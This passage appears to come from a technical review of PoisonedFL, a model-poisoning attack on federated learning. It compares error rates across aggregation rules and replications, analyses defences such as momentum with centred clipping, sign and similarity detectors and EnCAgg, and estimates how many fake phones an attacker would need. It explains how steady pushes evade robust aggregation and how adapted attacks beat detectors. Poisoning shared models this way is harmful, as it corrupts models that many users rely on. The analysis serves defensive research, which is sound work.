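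The networks were small too. The image networks had two convolutional layers and one hidden fully connected layer. Their layer sizes imply one to two million parameters for CIFAR-10 and at most about 260,000 for MNIST, compared with 21.8 million in ResNet-34.

### The main results

The table gives the error rates on CIFAR-10. For each rule, it also shows the most damaging of the seven earlier attacks.

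| Rule | No attack | Best earlier attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 34.16% | 95.03% (Min-Max) | 90.01% |
| Multi-Krum | 34.75% | 45.02% (optimised Fang) | 90.00% |
| Median | 34.47% | 61.04% (MPAF) | 90.01% |
| Trimmed mean | 34.68% | 67.73% (MPAF) | 90.00% |
| Norm bounding | 34.99% | 90.02% (MPAF) | 90.02% |
| FLTrust | 34.83% | 46.51% (Min-Sum) | 88.81% |
| FLAME | 37.52% | 43.26% (Min-Sum) | 80.12% |
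| FLCert | 37.92% | 61.63% (MPAF) | 90.00% |

Against the Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FLAME defences, PoisonedFL raised the error rate by 43 to 55 percentage points without using the genuine clients' updates. The best earlier attacks used those updates and raised it by at most 12 points.

Min-Max pushed the error under plain averaging above 90%, which is worse than guessing. A model can only do that by systematically avoiding the right answers, so the attack must contain information about the task. A random direction contains no such information, and PoisonedFL's errors stop at about the level of a constant answer. MNIST's 10,000 test images include 1,135 ones and 974 eights, so a model that always answers "1" has an error of 88.65%, and one that always answers "8" has an error of 90.26%. PoisonedFL produced exactly these errors under FLTrust and norm bounding.

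Across all 45 cases, the attack raised error by 15.84 to 90.67 points. Both extremes occurred on the Purchase dataset, the lowest under FLAME and the highest under plain averaging, which is not a defence. The largest increase against a defence was 87.93 points, for norm bounding on MNIST.

Xie and colleagues count 29 of the 45 cases as nearly random guessing or worse. Counting every error of 87% or more gives the same total, and shows how uneven the results are:

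| Dataset | Cases with an error of at least 87% (out of 9) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 |
| FEMNIST | 8 |
| MNIST | 7 |
| FashionMNIST | 4 |
| Purchase | 2 |

Five of the 29 are plain averaging, which offers no protection anyway.

### The weak cases

Models trained on Purchase were the hardest to damage. Under FLAME, the error reached only 28.09%, so the model still put 72% of customers in the right one of 100 classes. Under the trimmed mean, both Fang and its optimised version did more damage than PoisonedFL, at 65.23% against 53.86%. PoisonedFL led narrowly under FLTrust, at 67.27% against 65.16% for Min-Max, and under FLCert, at 43.56% against 40.05% for optimised Fang.

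Each main result is one figure with no measure of spread, so leads of two to four points could easily disappear in a repeat. In the six repeats on CIFAR-10 described earlier, the choice of signs changed the error by about six points under FLAME, where the damage was incomplete, and by less than two under norm bounding and FLTrust.

Purchase may have resisted the attack partly because of how its clients trained. The examples were spread evenly, and each training step used 128 of them, compared with 32 on the other datasets. Both conditions make genuine updates more alike, which reduces the bias that the median and the trimmed mean let through. Xie and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the Purchase network also differs from the others.

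### How the damage depends on the conditions

Xie and colleagues varied the number of fake clients on CIFAR-10 from 1% to 20% of the number of genuine clients. More fake clients did more damage, and 5% (60 fake clients, or about six in a typical round) was enough to break every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

This is less surprising given how the median works. With 5% fakes, the median shifts by about 0.06 standard deviations of the genuine values, a quarter of the shift at 20%, but even a small shift can add up over 10,000 rounds. Xie and colleagues report similar patterns on other datasets without giving the figures. CIFAR-10 was among the easiest datasets to ruin, so 5% may well be too few on Purchase, where 20% did not reduce the model to guessing under most of the defences.

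Uneven data made little difference to PoisonedFL. On CIFAR-10, the model's error stayed at about the level of random guessing, both when the classes were spread evenly across clients and when each class belonged to its own group of clients. Earlier attacks did less damage when the data were evenly spread. Training for ten local passes over the data instead of one didn't protect the model either.

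The attack also works when some rounds have no fake clients. In the FashionMNIST tests mentioned earlier, the damage was much the same when only 1% of clients, or about 14, took part in each round, even though some 8% of those rounds would have had no fake client. With so few clients per round, fakes would also outnumber genuine clients by chance in about four of 6,000 rounds, and no rule that relies on the majority can work in those.

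### Which parts of the attack matter

In one ablation, a test that changes a single component, the fake clients pushed every parameter equally instead of copying the estimated profile of the genuine updates. This made the attack much weaker under Multi-Krum and FLTrust but hardly affected it under several other rules. The variant with enormous updates did as much damage as the standard attack under the median, the trimmed mean and norm bounding, but much less under Multi-Krum. The fixed direction is therefore enough against rules that limit the effect of each update, but against filters the attacker must also imitate genuine updates.

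Xie and colleagues also tested the older attacks without information that fake clients lack. The fake clients reconstructed artificial training images from the first 40 global models and used them to run Fang and Min-Max. The images were good enough to train an MNIST classifier with an error of 9.94%, but with median aggregation Fang still left the global model's error at 4.71%, almost the same as with no attack. PoisonedFL raised it to 86.49%. An attacker restricted to fake clients therefore gains even more from PoisonedFL than the main comparison suggests.

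### Independent runs

Mouri and colleagues compared their own attack with earlier ones, including PoisonedFL. In most of their tests, a few dozen to 200 simulated clients all take part in every round, and 20% of them are malicious. They measure damage as the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the last tenth of training. The table compares their figures with the added error in the original experiments.

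| Rule | CIFAR-10: Xie | CIFAR-10: Mouri | MNIST: Xie | MNIST: Mouri | Purchase: Xie | Purchase: Mouri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 55.9 | 62.4 | 87.9 | 83.6 | 90.7 | 72.2 |
| Median | 55.5 | 38.2 | 81.8 | 8.3 | 53.8 | 35.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.3 | 50.9 | 86.6 | 14.0 | 45.5 | 43.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 55.3 | 3.5 | 73.2 | 4.7 | 62.5 | 4.7 |
| FLTrust | 54.0 | 6.1 | 85.2 | 7.2 | 45.8 | 3.2 |
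| FLAME | 42.6 | 8.9 | 85.7 | 3.6 | 15.8 | 3.8 |

In both studies, PoisonedFL ruins models trained with plain averaging, and the results for the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 and Purchase are broadly similar. The results for Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FLAME are completely different. In every setting that Mouri and colleagues tried, including two with thousands of clients, PoisonedFL lowered accuracy by less than nine points under FLTrust and FLAME.

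Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, ran the attack with 25 clients, nine of them malicious. That is a far larger share than in the other two studies. It moves the median by about 0.8 standard deviations per round, three times as far as in the original tests. Converted to error rates, their results under PoisonedFL are:

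| Rule | CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.00% | 90.00% | 99.27% |
| Trimmed mean | 90.00% | 90.00% | 99.27% |
| Median | 86.12% | 52.53% | 92.03% |
| Bulyan | 68.17% | 18.47% | 29.60% |
| Krum | 42.57% | 15.89% | 27.89% |
| DnC | 45.74% | 13.84% | 16.49% |
| CRAFT | 43.33% | 13.75% | 17.86% |

Bulyan selects updates much as Krum does and then trims the values for each parameter. DnC identifies suspicious directions among the updates and removes the clients whose updates lie far along them, but it requires a rough estimate of how many clients are malicious. CRAFT, Shome and Eiers's proposed defence, compresses and decompresses each update on the server, then gives less weight to clients whose updates respond differently from the majority's.

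The pattern resembles the one Mouri and colleagues reported. Rules that process each parameter separately failed badly, while most rules that evaluate whole updates held up, even with 36% malicious clients. On CIFAR-10, every rule in the study had an error of at least 40% under all six attacks tested, so PoisonedFL probably contributed little to Krum's 42.57% error.

The ranking of the attacks also changed. On FashionMNIST, Krum's error was 90% under Min-Max and Min-Sum but only 15.89% under PoisonedFL. In the original tests on the same dataset, PoisonedFL did far more damage than either attack against Multi-Krum, a related defence.

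### Why the results differ

Shorter training doesn't seem to explain the difference in results. Mouri and colleagues trained on MNIST for 275 rounds, against 6,000 in the original, but they used a learning rate of 1 instead of 0.01, so each round moved the model much farther. Rounds times learning rate comes to 275 in their test and 60 in the original (120 if we count the two steps a client takes to work through 50 images). By this measure, the attackers' push could add up to more in their test.

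A smaller spread among the genuine updates fits the MNIST results better. Mouri and colleagues distributed the classes evenly and used 256 images per step instead of 32. The larger batch alone reduces the random noise in a gradient by a factor of about 2.8. With a smaller spread, the median and the trimmed mean let through less bias, and a filter such as Multi-Krum can more easily detect a push in a random direction.

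Another test by Mouri and colleagues supports this. They repeated the Purchase experiment with 10,000 clients, of whom 1% took part in each round. If they divided the same training set among these clients, each had only about 16 examples, so genuine updates must have been much noisier. PoisonedFL's damage rose from 4.7 to 41.4 points under Multi-Krum and from 43.0 to 62.2 under the trimmed mean. The researchers point to the changing number of attackers per round, which may also have contributed.

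Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the damage under FLTrust and FLAME stayed below five points in that test. The two groups may have tested different defences under the name FLAME, since Mouri and colleagues describe a rule that discards updates too far from the global model, not one that compares angles. The gap under FLTrust is harder to explain, because both groups gave the server a small random sample of clean data.

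Implementation and tuning are another possible explanation. Mouri and colleagues say that PoisonedFL is highly sensitive to its parameters and transfers poorly to systems with few clients, but they report no test of that sensitivity. They were also promoting a rival attack, so they had little reason to tune PoisonedFL. Their large results table probably contains copying errors too, because several entries for Min-Max, Fang and A Little Is Enough match to two decimal places across two networks on FashionMNIST. The PoisonedFL entries differ between those networks.

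The evidence of damage is strongest for plain averaging and the trimmed mean. It is also fairly strong for the median, although the amount of damage varies widely. For Multi-Krum, the outcome seems to depend on how noisy the genuine updates are. Only the original experiments support the claim that PoisonedFL breaks FLTrust and FLAME.

### Common weaknesses in the tests

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the experiments in 50 papers on defences. About 30% of the papers used only MNIST, which the review calls intrinsically robust, and 40% used simplistic attacks. A defence tested under such conditions can look strong because the attack would have done little damage without it.

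If MNIST models are hard to damage, testing on them is biased against an attack, so ruining them is stronger evidence that the attack works than ruining a fragile model would be. Xie and colleagues ruined MNIST models in seven of nine cases. They also used four other datasets and gave most of the competing attacks more information than their own.

Khan and colleagues note that their criticisms can also apply to attacks, for instance when researchers test an attack only on small groups of institutions and never on large populations of devices. Xie and colleagues tested only large populations, and acknowledge that fake clients would find it harder to join a small group of verified banks or hospitals. Small groups may present a further obstacle, because in Mouri and colleagues' runs with few clients, the attack was often much weaker even when the malicious clients had already joined.

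The review also warns against training algorithms that converge slowly. Shome and Eiers used one of these, FedSGD, in which each client sends a single gradient per round instead of training for several steps.

The models trained without an attack in the original study weren't always well trained. On FEMNIST with plain averaging, the error fell from 25.67% to 17.58% under the Min-Sum attack. Min-Sum builds its updates from the average of the genuine updates, so the fake clients may have sped up unfinished training. If so, some of the baseline errors are higher than these networks could achieve.

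### Would better or larger models hold up?

The CIFAR-10 error of about 34% without an attack is high. Mouri and colleagues' AlexNet models had errors of roughly 13 to 20%, and Sun and colleagues' centrally trained ResNet-34 had an error under 6%. A weak model has smaller margins between its top two classes, so a smaller displacement of its parameters might change its predictions. But poor accuracy can't be the main reason for the collapse, because the same attack ruined MNIST models that had been about 98% accurate.

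The effect of model size is harder to judge. Mouri and colleagues trained a small fully connected network and an AlexNet on FashionMNIST, with 40 clients and 250 rounds each. Without an attack, the two were about equally accurate. PoisonedFL lowered the small network's accuracy by 10.1 points under the median and 11.8 under the trimmed mean, and the AlexNet's by 20.7 and 25.4. We would expect this if these rules limit how far an attack can push each parameter but not the total length of the push. However, the two networks also differ in design, so size may not be the cause.

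None of these three studies attacked a transformer or a model that had already been trained on other data. A pretrained model might be safer, whatever its architecture, because fine-tuning usually takes fewer and smaller steps than training from scratch, so a steady push would accumulate less. For a run of 100 rounds at a learning rate of 0.001, the number of rounds multiplied by the learning rate is 0.1, compared with 300 for the CIFAR-10 experiments of Xie and colleagues. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale each step, though, so the real difference could be much smaller.

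## Which defences that use memory resist a steady push?

After proving that memoryless rules fail, Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a defence that uses memory. It combines worker momentum, which averages each worker's updates over many rounds, with centred clipping, which limits how far any one worker can pull the new result from the previous round's result.

### Worker momentum

Each genuine worker $i$ keeps a running average $m_i^t$ of its gradients and sends the server this average instead of its latest gradient $g_i^t$:

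$$m_i^t=(1-\beta)\,g_i^t+\beta\,m_i^{t-1}$$

The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets the length of the memory. At $\beta$ = 0.99, the average covers roughly the last 100 rounds.

If the noise in the gradients is independent from round to round, the running average shrinks its standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$ but leaves a steady bias at full size. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a malicious worker adds a steady bias of 0.3$\sigma$ to otherwise ordinary gradients. The bias is too small to detect in a single round, but at $\beta$ = 0.99 the noise falls to 0.07$\sigma$, and the bias is more than four times as large.

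Malicious workers can skip the averaging and send any values they like. But the bias they can introduce into the median or the trimmed mean is proportional to the spread of the genuine values, so a smaller spread limits that bias. The table shows the effect on the median when one sixth of the workers are malicious, ignoring the pull of genuine training.

| $\beta$ | Spread of genuine values | Bias per round | Total over 6,000 rounds |
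|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\sigma$ | 0.25$\sigma$ | 1,500$\sigma$ |
| 0.9 | 0.23$\sigma$ | 0.057$\sigma$ | 344$\sigma$ |
| 0.99 | 0.07$\sigma$ | 0.018$\sigma$ | 106$\sigma$ |

The push still adds up at $\beta$ = 0.99, but 14 times more slowly. Genuine training pulls the model back about as strongly as before, so the displacement should level off at about a fourteenth of its former size.

Momentum also distinguishes the two one-parameter problems behind the lower bound for memoryless rules. In the honest problem, every worker occasionally sends the unusual value, so if $x$ stays fixed, each worker's running average settles near $\mu x-1/6$, and so does the median of these averages. In the attacked problem, the genuine workers' averages stay at $\mu x$, and so does the median.

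This depends on the noise being temporary. Clients with different data disagree in much the same way every round, so averaging over time doesn't remove that disagreement. If half of the variance between genuine clients comes from differences in their data, setting $\beta$ = 0.99 reduces the median's bias only from 0.25 to 0.18 standard deviations.

### Centred clipping

Norm bounding limits the length of each update, measured from zero. Centred clipping measures from the previous round's aggregate $v$ instead:

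$$v_{\text{new}}=v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-v)\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i-v\rVert}\Big)$$

In the earlier example, five clients sent 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50. If the previous aggregate was 1.0 and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.2, the rule treats the 50 as 1.2 and returns 1.08. The average of the four genuine values is 1.05.

Clipping alone does not stop a steady push. If the rule leaves the genuine values unclipped, malicious workers who make up one sixth of the total and all push in the same direction can hold the aggregate about $\tau/5$ away from the genuine average in every round. The advantage over norm bounding is that $\tau$ can be much smaller than $M$, because $\tau$ only has to cover the differences between the genuine values and the previous aggregate, whereas $M$ has to cover whole updates. Momentum helps keep those differences small, because the workers' running averages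 lie close together and change slowly.

The rule needs little computation, and the amount grows in proportion to the number of workers, while the computation for Krum's pairwise comparisons grows with the square of that number. Karimireddy and colleagues say the rule is also compatible with secure aggregation, unlike most of the other defences.

The name "centred clipping" does not always refer to the same rule. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) omits the centre from its formula and clips each gradient relative to zero. This is norm bounding, so results published under the name "centred clipping" may not apply to the original rule.

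### What the guarantee covers

For $n$ workers, a malicious share $\delta$ and $T$ rounds, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that momentum with a suitable aggregation rule keeps the average squared length of the gradient below the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\Big(\frac1n+\delta\Big)}$$

This bound approaches zero as training continues, but halving it takes four times as many rounds. For memoryless rules, the corresponding error never disappears. Adding workers shrinks only the $1/n$ term, so the attackers' share still determines how long training must last.

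The proof makes the same assumptions about noise and attackers as Theorem II, including that the same workers are malicious throughout. In practice, the noise assumption means that all workers draw their data from the same distribution. The proof also requires every worker to send an update in every round, and the aggregation rule to be robust against a share $\delta$ of malicious workers.

For centred clipping, Karimireddy and colleagues proved this robustness only when at most 10% of workers are malicious. In the standard PoisonedFL experiment, 16.7% of clients are fake, and at that share the bound on the clipping error grows with each pass of the rule instead of shrinking, so it guarantees nothing. Even at 10%, the bound is loose, allowing the aggregate to be about 20 times as far from the genuine average as two genuine workers are from each other. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try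 to optimise these constants, and the rule may well work much better than the proof guarantees.

A model can also be displaced far along flat directions and still have a small gradient, as the earlier calculation showed. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the model stays close to the one honest training would have produced.

### How the pair performed

Karimireddy and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. Five workers were malicious in most tests, and eleven in tests of inner-product manipulation, where attackers send a small negative multiple of the genuine average. However, an appendix gives eleven for every attack. Without momentum, all the robust rules, including centred clipping, lost a lot of accuracy under A Little Is Enough. Momentum generally improved every rule. Centred clipping with momentum did best in almost all tests and came very close to training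 without attackers under both A Little Is Enough and inner-product manipulation. The paper plots the accuracies as curves, without exact figures.

These results are stronger evidence for momentum than for clipping. In a separate test without momentum, final accuracy was stable for clipping thresholds from 0.1 to 1,000. A threshold of 1,000 is probably larger than any gradient's norm, in which case the rule was plain averaging. Plain averaging also did best against the A Little Is Enough attack in the experiments of Baruch and colleagues. An attack that sends enormous updates would test the clipping much harder.

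The theorem assumes each worker sends one gradient per round, but federated clients usually train for several steps. Karimireddy and colleagues also tested centred clipping on MNIST with up to 32 local steps and found that more steps helped, but that test had no attacker. In 2022, Özfatura and colleagues published an attack that defeats centred clipping.

Xie and colleagues tested eight defences against PoisonedFL, but none uses worker momentum or centred clipping, and no one appears to have published a test of the pair against it since. The arithmetic above suggests that momentum would slow the attack considerably if clients had similar data and took part in every round. Xie and colleagues' MNIST experiments met neither condition, so the same defence would probably have helped less there.

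Safeguard, which Allen-Zhu and colleagues published in 2021, keeps its memory on the server and removes workers whose history looks suspicious. Karimireddy and colleagues criticise its proof for assuming that the noise never exceeds a fixed limit, which excludes even normally distributed noise. Safeguard also filters each round using information from the previous one, so every malicious worker can get one enormous update into the model before it is removed. It then has to either ban suspects permanently and risk losing genuine workers, or lift the bans periodically and let attackers back in.

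### Detectors that look for erratic clients

Memory helps only if the server uses it to look for the right pattern. FLDetector, one of the eight defences in the PoisonedFL tests, predicts each client's update from earlier ones and flags clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. This method relies on the assumption that attackers are less consistent than genuine clients.

Xie and colleagues tested FLDetector under favourable conditions. All clients took part in each of 300 rounds of detection, after which the server was to remove the flagged clients and train a new model from scratch with the median. FLDetector classified every malicious client as benign on all five datasets, so the server trained the new model with all of them still taking part. A push with fixed signs is probably easier to predict than a genuine update, which varies with the examples in each batch. The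 variant of PoisonedFL that sends enormous updates did much less damage, so FLDetector offers some protection against cruder attacks.

FLANDERS (Gabrielli et al., 2023) treats the clients' recent updates as a time series, forecasts the next round's updates, and discards those that are far from the forecast. It is designed for extreme attacks, which cause sudden jumps. A steady push causes no jump after the first round, and earlier rounds help to predict it, so FLANDERS could easily miss it, as FLDetector does.

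FLANDERS predates PoisonedFL, and a later comparison, *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026), doesn't settle whether it resists a steady push. Behfar and Mortier tested a simplified version of FLANDERS against backdoors, a slow drift and scaled-up gradients. They reduced each update to 128 numbers because storing a history of complete updates took too much memory. Their version still used the most memory and computing time of the methods they compared.

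They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a malicious case a higher score than a harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Against backdoors, with a fifth of the clients available in each round, their version of FLANDERS started higher but fell to about 0.55.

Detection also tends to come after the model has absorbed many malicious updates, because the server needs enough history to identify an attacker. Xie and colleagues assumed that the server would then retrain from scratch. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) instead presents a method intended to repair the model without full retraining. It also describes MUD-HoG, another defence that tracks each client's gradients across rounds and averages only the updates of clients it classifies as benign.

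### Detectors designed for PoisonedFL

Xie and colleagues also tried to detect clients whose updates are too consistent. Their sign detector counts how many parameters change sign between a client's consecutive updates and sums the counts over recent rounds. A PoisonedFL client scores zero. Late in training, when the signs of genuine updates are partly random, a genuine client with a million-parameter model might flip several hundred thousand signs in a single round.

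The server fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores and flags the group with the lower average. If the two averages are closer together than the spread within either group, it flags nobody, since the difference could be due to chance.

A similarity detector uses the same clustering but scores each client by the average squared distance to the most similar other updates over the last 20 rounds. All fake clients in PoisonedFL send the same update, so their score is also zero. The server needs the number of fake clients to decide how many neighbours to compare, and Xie and colleagues gave it that number. FoolsGold, an older defence based on a similar idea, gives less weight to clients whose contributions are very alike, but struggles when attackers vary their updates, according to *When Clients Are Orchestrated*.

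Both detectors accurately identified the standard attack's fake clients in tests on CIFAR-10 with the median, the trimmed mean and norm bounding, but an adapted attack defeated both detectors.

A similarity detector also depends on the attackers acting together. In the attack by Mouri and colleagues, each compromised device builds its malicious update from its own data without contacting the others, so the updates may differ.

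Detecting the drift itself might be more reliable, because the attack can't do damage without it. The server could add up each client's updates over many rounds and look for unusually long sums, which a steady push produces. Worker momentum relies on the same effect. But a genuine client with unusual data also pushes in a steady direction, so a server that removed every client with a long sum would lose valuable data.

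### Rescaling the total displacement

A server could also leave the clients alone and correct the final model. Because PoisonedFL makes the total displacement very long, Xie and colleagues tried shrinking it to a fixed length $B$:

$$w^T\;\leftarrow\;w^0+B\,\frac{w^T-w^0}{\lVert w^T-w^0\rVert}$$

On Purchase with the median, this reduced the error, but the error remained high at every length they tried.

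Rescaling multiplies every parameter's displacement by the same factor, so it can't change the direction. Under the median, 99.88% of the parameters had moved the way the attacker's signs specified, and the same parameters are still displaced that way after rescaling.

Suppose honest learning contributed a displacement of length 30 and the attack added a perpendicular one of length 708. The total is about 709, the length measured on Purchase. Scaling the total down to 30 leaves an attack component of almost 30 and an honest component of only 1.3. This removes most of the damage, but also most of what the model learned. A larger $B$ keeps more of the learning and more of the damage. Recovering the honest component would require knowing which part of the displacement came from the attack.

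Rescaling needs only the initial and final models. It keeps no record of who sent which update, so the lower bound for memoryless rules still applies.

### Comparing several models

Behfar and Mortier's own defence trains several models at once, three in their main experiments. In each round, every model learns from its own random sample of clients. The server measures how far apart the models' parameters are and how much their losses differ on a shared set of test prompts. If one model strays unusually far from the others, the server traces the anomaly to the clients that trained that model and can isolate them or restore an earlier version of the model.

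This should work when one model happens to receive more poison than the others. A steady push affects all of them, however. Suppose each model averages $n$ updates, a share $p$ of which are malicious and identical. As before, $a$ is the distance of the malicious update from the genuine average, and $\rho$ is the typical distance of a genuine update from it. After one round from a common start, Behfar and Mortier's theorem then gives an expected squared distance between two models of

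$$\frac{2}{n}\Big(p(1-p)\,a^2+(1-p)\,\rho^2\Big)$$

The attack moves each model by $pa$ per round on average, but this shared movement cancels when the server compares the models. Only chance differences in the number of malicious clients per model remain. With $p$ = 1/6 and $n$ = 30, a steady attack over 1,000 rounds shifts every model by about 167$a$, ignoring the pull of genuine training, but drives two models only about 3$a$ apart.

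The attack can even make the models more alike, because identical malicious updates replace noisy genuine ones and so reduce the random differences between models. Without the attack, the expected squared distance is $2\rho^2/n$, and the formula gives a smaller value whenever $(1-p)a^2 < \rho^2$. Behfar and Mortier acknowledge that coordinated attackers can partly offset the increase in distance, but under the formula they can also turn it into a decrease.

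Their measurements are consistent with this. With a fifth of the clients available, the AUC against backdoors was about 0.75 to 0.9. When they compared types of attack, scaled-up gradients were the easiest to detect, with an AUC that peaked at about 0.8 in the early rounds. A slow drift, the closest of their attacks to PoisonedFL, was the hardest, with an AUC typically between 0.3 and 0.45. A value below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate poisoned cases as less suspicious than clean ones. They cite PoisonedFL as a motivation but did not test it.

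The experiments were also small, with 100 simulated clients and prompts from a short hand-picked list of sentence openings. They ran for only 20 rounds, so a steady push had little time to build up.

Behfar and Mortier report modest overhead, with less running time per round than any other method they tested. The running time is hard to accept at face value, because the comparison includes a system with no defence, which maintains only one model. Splitting the clients among several models also leaves each model with fewer updates per round.

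### A few clients known to be honest

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, assume that the server knows at least two clients to be honest. In each round, their method goes through these steps:

1. The server finds the two directions in which the updates vary most and plots every update as a point in that plane.
2. It groups nearby points, using distances between the trusted clients to decide what counts as near. It keeps the group that contains the trusted clients, or the nearest group if none does, along with points that belong to no group.
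3. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of this group. They act as bridges to genuine updates that lie slightly outside it.
4. The server groups the points again and averages the original updates of the real clients that end up in the honest group.

EnCAgg carries only the small network over from one round to the next, so it has no memory of how clients behaved. The trusted clients offer a different way around the lower bound. The server could tell the two one-parameter problems apart by watching a single trusted client over many rounds, since that client would sometimes send the unusual value in the honest problem and never in the attacked one. EnCAgg could be extended to keep such a record.

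PoisonedFL's identical updates should stand out in the plane that EnCAgg uses. In the earlier simplified picture, genuine updates deviate from their average in nearly perpendicular directions. With 24 fakes among 144 clients, the push contributes a variance of about 0.139$a^2$ along a single direction, while each genuine deviation contributes about 0.007$\rho^2$ along its own. The push therefore becomes the main direction of variation once $a$ exceeds about 0.22$\rho$, whereas Multi-Krum's distance test has trouble detecting pushes smaller than $\rho$. The margin is probably smaller in practice, because real updates also vary in common directions. Still, this may explain why DnC, which looks for suspicious directions in a similar way, held up against PoisonedFL in the runs by Shome and Eiers.

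The published tests of EnCAgg cover A Little Is Enough, Min-Max and UA-FedRec, an attack on news recommendation, but not PoisonedFL. The malicious clients in these tests sometimes behave honestly. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, the model reached 81.57% accuracy without an attack and between 80.39% and 81.86% under all three attacks, whether 10% or 60% of the clients were malicious. With 60% malicious clients, A Little Is Enough reduced FLTrust's accuracy to 20.19%. In another test, apparently on MNIST, EnCAgg's accuracy was 94.67% with 60% malicious clients, even though the attacker knew its procedure and the genuine updates.

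With 60% malicious clients, only eight of the 20 were honest, and EnCAgg allows up to half of those to be trusted clients known in advance. Knowing four of the eight is a considerable advantage that would be hard to reproduce in an open service with thousands of phones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues give no running times. The server also has to see individual updates, so EnCAgg doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation.

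### Making the model harder to damage

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Stability Defense Against Model Poisoning in Federated Learning*, try to make the model less sensitive to whatever gets through. Genuine clients add a penalty to their training loss based on the Jacobian $J$, the table of slopes of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters. For a small random sign push of size $e$ per parameter, the expected squared change in the outputs is about

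$$e^2\,\lVert J\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert J\rVert^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. Halving $\lVert J\rVert$ therefore doubles the push that the model can take for the same change in its outputs. An improved version of the method covers all the model's outputs, which avoids a slight slowdown in training that the original causes.

The method keeps no record of the clients and works with any aggregation rule. Guo and colleagues report that it reduced model instability under attack by up to 99.93% and improved accuracy by 0.15% to 9.83% when combined with existing robust rules. The clients' devices do most of the extra computation because they have to calculate the penalty during training.

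The study concentrates on Fang and A Little Is Enough, neither of which pushes the model in a fixed random direction. For PoisonedFL, greater stability would delay the damage, and it could have a drawback over a long run. Smaller slopes usually go with lower curvature $h$, which weakens the genuine clients' pull. In the earlier simple model, a steady push $b$ leaves the parameter displaced by $b/(rh)$, and the final rise in the loss is

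$$\frac{b^2}{2r^2h}$$

A flatter model would therefore end up with a higher loss if training lasted long enough for the displacement to level off. But the penalty also makes the model less likely to move into more sensitive regions, so only a test could show which effect is stronger.

### The defences compared

| Defence | What it remembers | What it assumes | Attacks in the published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
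| Worker momentum with centred clipping | running average of each worker's gradients; previous aggregate | similar data; same attackers throughout; at most 10% malicious for the proof | A Little Is Enough, inner-product manipulation, flipped bits and labels; no known test against PoisonedFL |
| FLDetector | each client's past updates | attackers are less consistent than genuine clients | PoisonedFL: missed every malicious client |
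| Sign detector | each client's recent sign changes | attackers are more consistent than genuine clients | PoisonedFL: caught the standard attack, failed against an adapted one |
| Similarity detector | distances between clients over 20 rounds | attackers send similar updates; server knows their number | PoisonedFL: caught the standard attack, failed against an adapted one |
| Rescaling | initial model | harm comes mainly from the length of the displacement | PoisonedFL: error fell but stayed high |
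| FLANDERS | time series of client updates | attacks depart from the forecast | simplified version: backdoors, slow drift, scaled gradients |
| Model multiplicity | several models and their differences | poison affects the models unequally | backdoors, slow drift (AUC 0.3 to 0.45), scaled gradients |
| EnCAgg | only its point generator | server knows at least two honest clients | A Little Is Enough, Min-Max, UA-FedRec, an attack adapted to EnCAgg |
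| Model stability | nothing | genuine clients train with the penalty | mainly Fang and A Little Is Enough |

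## Could this happen in a real deployment?

In the standard PoisonedFL experiment, one participant in six is fake. Researchers disagree about whether an attacker could control that large a share of a running service. Xie and colleagues argue that fake phones are cheap to create with emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that so few participants in production systems are malicious that simple defences are enough. Two of its four authors worked at Google, which runs the Gboard keyboard.

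### How many devices would an attacker need?

Shejwalkar and colleagues object that published attacks assume control of up to 25% of all clients. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. They put the practical limit at 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device, and at 0.1% for data poisoning, which only requires feeding bad examples to a working app. These limits come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of compromised devices.

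The table converts their limits, and two ratios from the PoisonedFL experiments, into numbers of devices. The last column uses their estimate of about $25 per phone.

| Attacker's clients, relative to genuine ones | Service with 100,000 users | Service with 1 billion users | Cost of phones for 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 100,000 | $2.5 million |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1 million | $25 million |
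| 5% | 5,000 | 50 million | $1.25 billion |
| 20% | 20,000 | 200 million | $5 billion |

The attacker also has running costs, because they have to modify the phones, avoid anti-malware services and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Anyone who controlled that many phones could make money more directly through stolen logins, advertising fraud or ransomware. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider an insider at the app's maker a more plausible route to a double-digit share, but that insider could probably control the server too.

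A smaller service is much easier to attack. If it has 100,000 users, controlling 5% of them would take $125,000 worth of phones, and 5% was enough to break most defences on CIFAR-10.

Counting installations may also overstate how many fake clients the attacker needs. Real phones are often offline or in use, while a fake client can always be available. If each real phone were available 5% of the time, about 50 million of a billion could take part at any moment. Ten million fake clients that were always available would make up one sixth of the available clients, although they equal 1% of the installations. A server can reduce this advantage by limiting how often each client takes part.

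### Compromised phones and fake ones

Cao and Gong replied to *Back to the Drawing Board* in 2022. They accept that compromising a large share of genuine phones costs too much, but argue that the paper's conclusion fails once an attacker can create clients with free emulators.

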